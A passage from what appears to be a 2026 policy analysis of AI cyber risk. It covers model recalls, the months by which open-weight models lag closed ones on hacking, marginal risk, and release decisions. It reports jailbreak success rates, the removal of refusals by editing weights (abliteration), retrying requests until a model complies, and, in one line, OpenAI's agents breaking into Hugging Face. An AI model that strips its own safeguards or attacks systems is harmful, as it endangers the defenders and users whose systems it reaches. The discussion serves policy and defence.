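Recall leaves most releases alone and relies on what people find in real use. It is quick when the developer hosts the model. However, it can't take back an exploit that someone has already obtained, and it hurts customers who did nothing wrong. The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took a tool away from defenders in Project Glasswing. Its wording also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

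On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably a law that lets the government recall a model, backed by compulsory testing of the few models near a dangerous threshold. Congress would have to define what justifies a recall order, require officials to give the developer their evidence, and provide for a rapid appeal. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the process. Emergency orders could still take effect at once, but would expire within days unless officials proved their case. Under such a law, the government could have suspended Fable 5 on June 12, but would have had to show within days why Amazon's findings mattered when Haiku could reproduce the exploit.

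Even that arrangement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve a release. Outsiders can reduce the risk of such attacks only if they can see what happens during development. California receives a summary of internal use a few times a year, but an embedded evaluator could see much more.

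## Does holding back help when similar models are freely available?

Holding a model back helps while it is clearly better than anything attackers can download. Most 2026 estimates of that lead range from four to seven months. The benefit depends largely on what defenders fix in that time.

### The objection

A criminal who wants an exploit can download an open-weight model, remove its refusal training, and run it on their own computers, where no developer can monitor it. If that model is good enough, the blocks and identity checks on closed models burden only honest people.

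A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Its successor, GLM-5.3, is better evidence for the objection. In Anthropic's tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by about the end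 of August, less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its warning deserves some suspicion. But Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra, found GLM-5.3 dangerous too. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

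Some of GLM-5.3's skill may come from memorized code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined relied partly on code the model had reconstructed from memory. Such recall would help an attacker much less against private or newly written software.

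The objection therefore mostly holds for exploit writing at the level that worried Anthropic in April, but not for the best closed models of the autumn, which are much better at carrying out a whole attack.

### How far open models lag

Testers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The error ranges of the two scores overlap.

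Epoch's index covers general ability, so it is only a rough guide to hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, tested hacking directly. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

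UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also did not try especially hard to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they looked. An attacker would also pay less to use them. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Two later estimates of GLM-5.3's lag disagree. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, put it at around four months, according to the Straits Times. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 launched in August. Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had just come out, while six to seven months earlier, the best public models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates therefore differ partly on whether open models have caught up with the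 large jump in hacking skill that UK AISI saw in April.

| Estimate (2026) | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
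| NIST, September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures could be too low. Developers use their best models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that private benchmarks could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may make them perform worse.

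An open model that lags by only a few months can also be much less capable than the best closed model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on that index.

Estimates for biology are scarcer, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other skills. The closest comparison comes from OpenAI, which tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model less than four months older, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. These results suggest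 that open models lag closed ones only briefly on biology exams, but such exams no longer separate strong models well, so the lag in useful help could be longer.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term, the baseline, is a guess about what attackers would do otherwise. Zhang notes that many risk analyses rely on marginal risk, although people often struggle to agree on the baseline.

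In an invented example, criminals break into 100 companies a year with ordinary tools and 150 with the best model they can download. They would break into 170 if they could also use a new closed model without its blocks. Selling that model unblocked would therefore lead to 70 more break-ins a year than in a world without AI models, but only 20 more than today. If an equally good open-weight model will come out in four months anyway, the sale adds break-ins only for those four months, or about 7 in total.

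The last comparison is the most relevant for a single decision, because it counts only the harm the developer can prevent, but it is a poor basis for a whole policy. If each of five successive models adds 20 break-ins a year, every release looks minor, yet together they add 100 a year. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

GLM-5.3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It added almost nothing to the exploit-writing skill that Mythos Preview already had, but most attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview. They could use GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 was clearly better than that. On another Anthropic test, Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. Z.ai could have claimed that its release changed little only if Anthropic had already made the same skill public.

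How much a model helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, without such models, researchers can already find many of the flaws Mythos finds. A strong model therefore mostly makes experts faster, but someone who could never have written an exploit may gain much more.

### What a delay buys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders fix half of the remaining serious flaws every three months. The share left after t months is

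(1/2)^(t/3)

If attackers get a comparable model after a lag of four months, about 40% of the flaws remain for them to use. After seven months, about 20% remain. The result depends heavily on the repair rate:

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

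Extending the delay from four months to seven helps most when defenders fix flaws at a moderate rate. Defenders who halve their remaining flaws every month have fixed nearly all of them by month four, and those who take a year to halve them have fixed few by month seven.

Defenders would have fixed some flaws anyway. If they fix half their remaining flaws every 12 months without the restricted model and every three months with it, early access cuts the share still unfixed after four months from 79% to 40%. A delay during which nobody could use the model would leave it at 79%, so the benefit comes from giving defenders a head start.

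Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's own improved techniques for using them, so access explains only part of it.

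The length of the head start depended on when a defender got access. The first Glasswing members had a Mythos model for almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Those that joined in June had three months or less. Security teams outside the programme had no head start, because they had to wait until October 6, more than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3. The vetted model they then got was stronger, though.

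The example also leaves out flaws in new code, and it counts a flaw as gone once defenders fix it, even if users haven't installed the fix. In Epoch's October tests, GLM-5.3 took Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the user. The time to fix half the flaws therefore has to include the time users take to install the fixes.

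Attacks with a smaller model can be even cheaper. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a model cost of $20.40. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good before models with such skills could be downloaded, but argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run Flash day and night.

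So far, the public record shows less harm than these tests might suggest. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against an immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that criminals aren't using the model, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and a model running on private computers leaves its developer no records.

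### Delay in biology

People can't be patched against a new virus the way software can, so a delay doesn't by itself make them less vulnerable. It still prevents harm while it lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that free access to a dangerous biology skill would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. A four-month delay would avoid about 33 expected deaths and a seven-month delay about 58. After the delay, people would face the full risk, whereas with hacking, defenders who used the time well would face a smaller risk from then on.

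Delaying access to biology capabilities could still allow time to prepare. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks, governments could improve early detection and vaccine production, and researchers could finish a proper uplift trial. Most of this takes longer than four to seven months, so one developer's restrictions won't allow enough time unless other developers, including those that publish weights, also wait.

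### Copying and theft

Open models can catch up faster through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a closed model's answers, often collected through many accounts. In a memorandum of April 23, the White House accused foreign developers of doing this secretly, but argued that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this claim had been true until a few months earlier, and gives the hacking skill of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

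Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the memorandum better. CAISI reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint test with UK AISI, higher than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading US models as 76.2% and suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Distillation would make sense as a reason if the closed models blocked most requests for exploits, because Moonshot would have had few good exploits to train on. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it copied, if anything.

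Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blocking exploit requests on a closed model may slow a rival that copies its answers, but it can't stop one that trains for the skill directly, as Z.ai did.

Developers use classifiers like Fable 5's to detect copying, along with records that can reveal accounts working together. Identity checks also make it harder to open hundreds of accounts. These measures can affect innocent customers, since a company that uses a model to label a million documents may look much like a copier.

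Theft of the weights would remove the lag, because the thief would have the original model and could train away its refusals. Developers guard against this with measures such as OpenAI's encryption of Astra, and Anthropic covers its security controls in its regular Risk Reports. A determined state might still succeed, but it would probably keep the stolen model secret. Theft is therefore more likely to help spies than ordinary criminals, though a leak to the public would help both.

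### How developers decide to publish weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

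*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary hold with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to find obvious faults in the safeguards, but it gives defenders little time to fix flaws in their systems. If defenders fix half of those flaws every three months, they would fix only about 10% in two weeks.

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI mainly wanted to know how the model would behave after someone had tampered with it. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. It published the weights anyway. Other open models already scored about as well, so the marginal risk probably looked small.

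Zhang wants developers to state before testing which attackers they have in mind, and to describe each one's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would make results easier to interpret. A test with a novice who has one afternoon, for example, is weak evidence of what a funded group could do with a year to retrain the model.

The only Z.ai safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded is its training to refuse, which is easy to undo. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, a method called abliteration, and the model could still do most of its normal work. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers repeated the request. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is probably harder to reverse, because the model then lacks the knowledge. Someone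 who downloads the model can still teach it the missing skill with enough data and computing power.

Developers and users still have good reasons to want open models. UK AISI warns about the risks but also lists the benefits: organisations can run the models privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Researchers can study the weights. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should also be available to maintainers of open-source software and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few closed developers.

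Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his view that a system able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

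Both describe real defenders. Hugging Face had the staff to use an open model in an emergency, while many hospitals depend on suppliers for their updates. Z.ai could have served both better by extending its own plan and letting vetted defenders use GLM-5.3 on its servers for several months before publishing the weights. Hugging Face would have had a tool, and the hospitals' suppliers would have had time to patch. No government rule pushes Z.ai to wait that long. Even the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and a developer that waits alone could lose users to competitors that release sooner.
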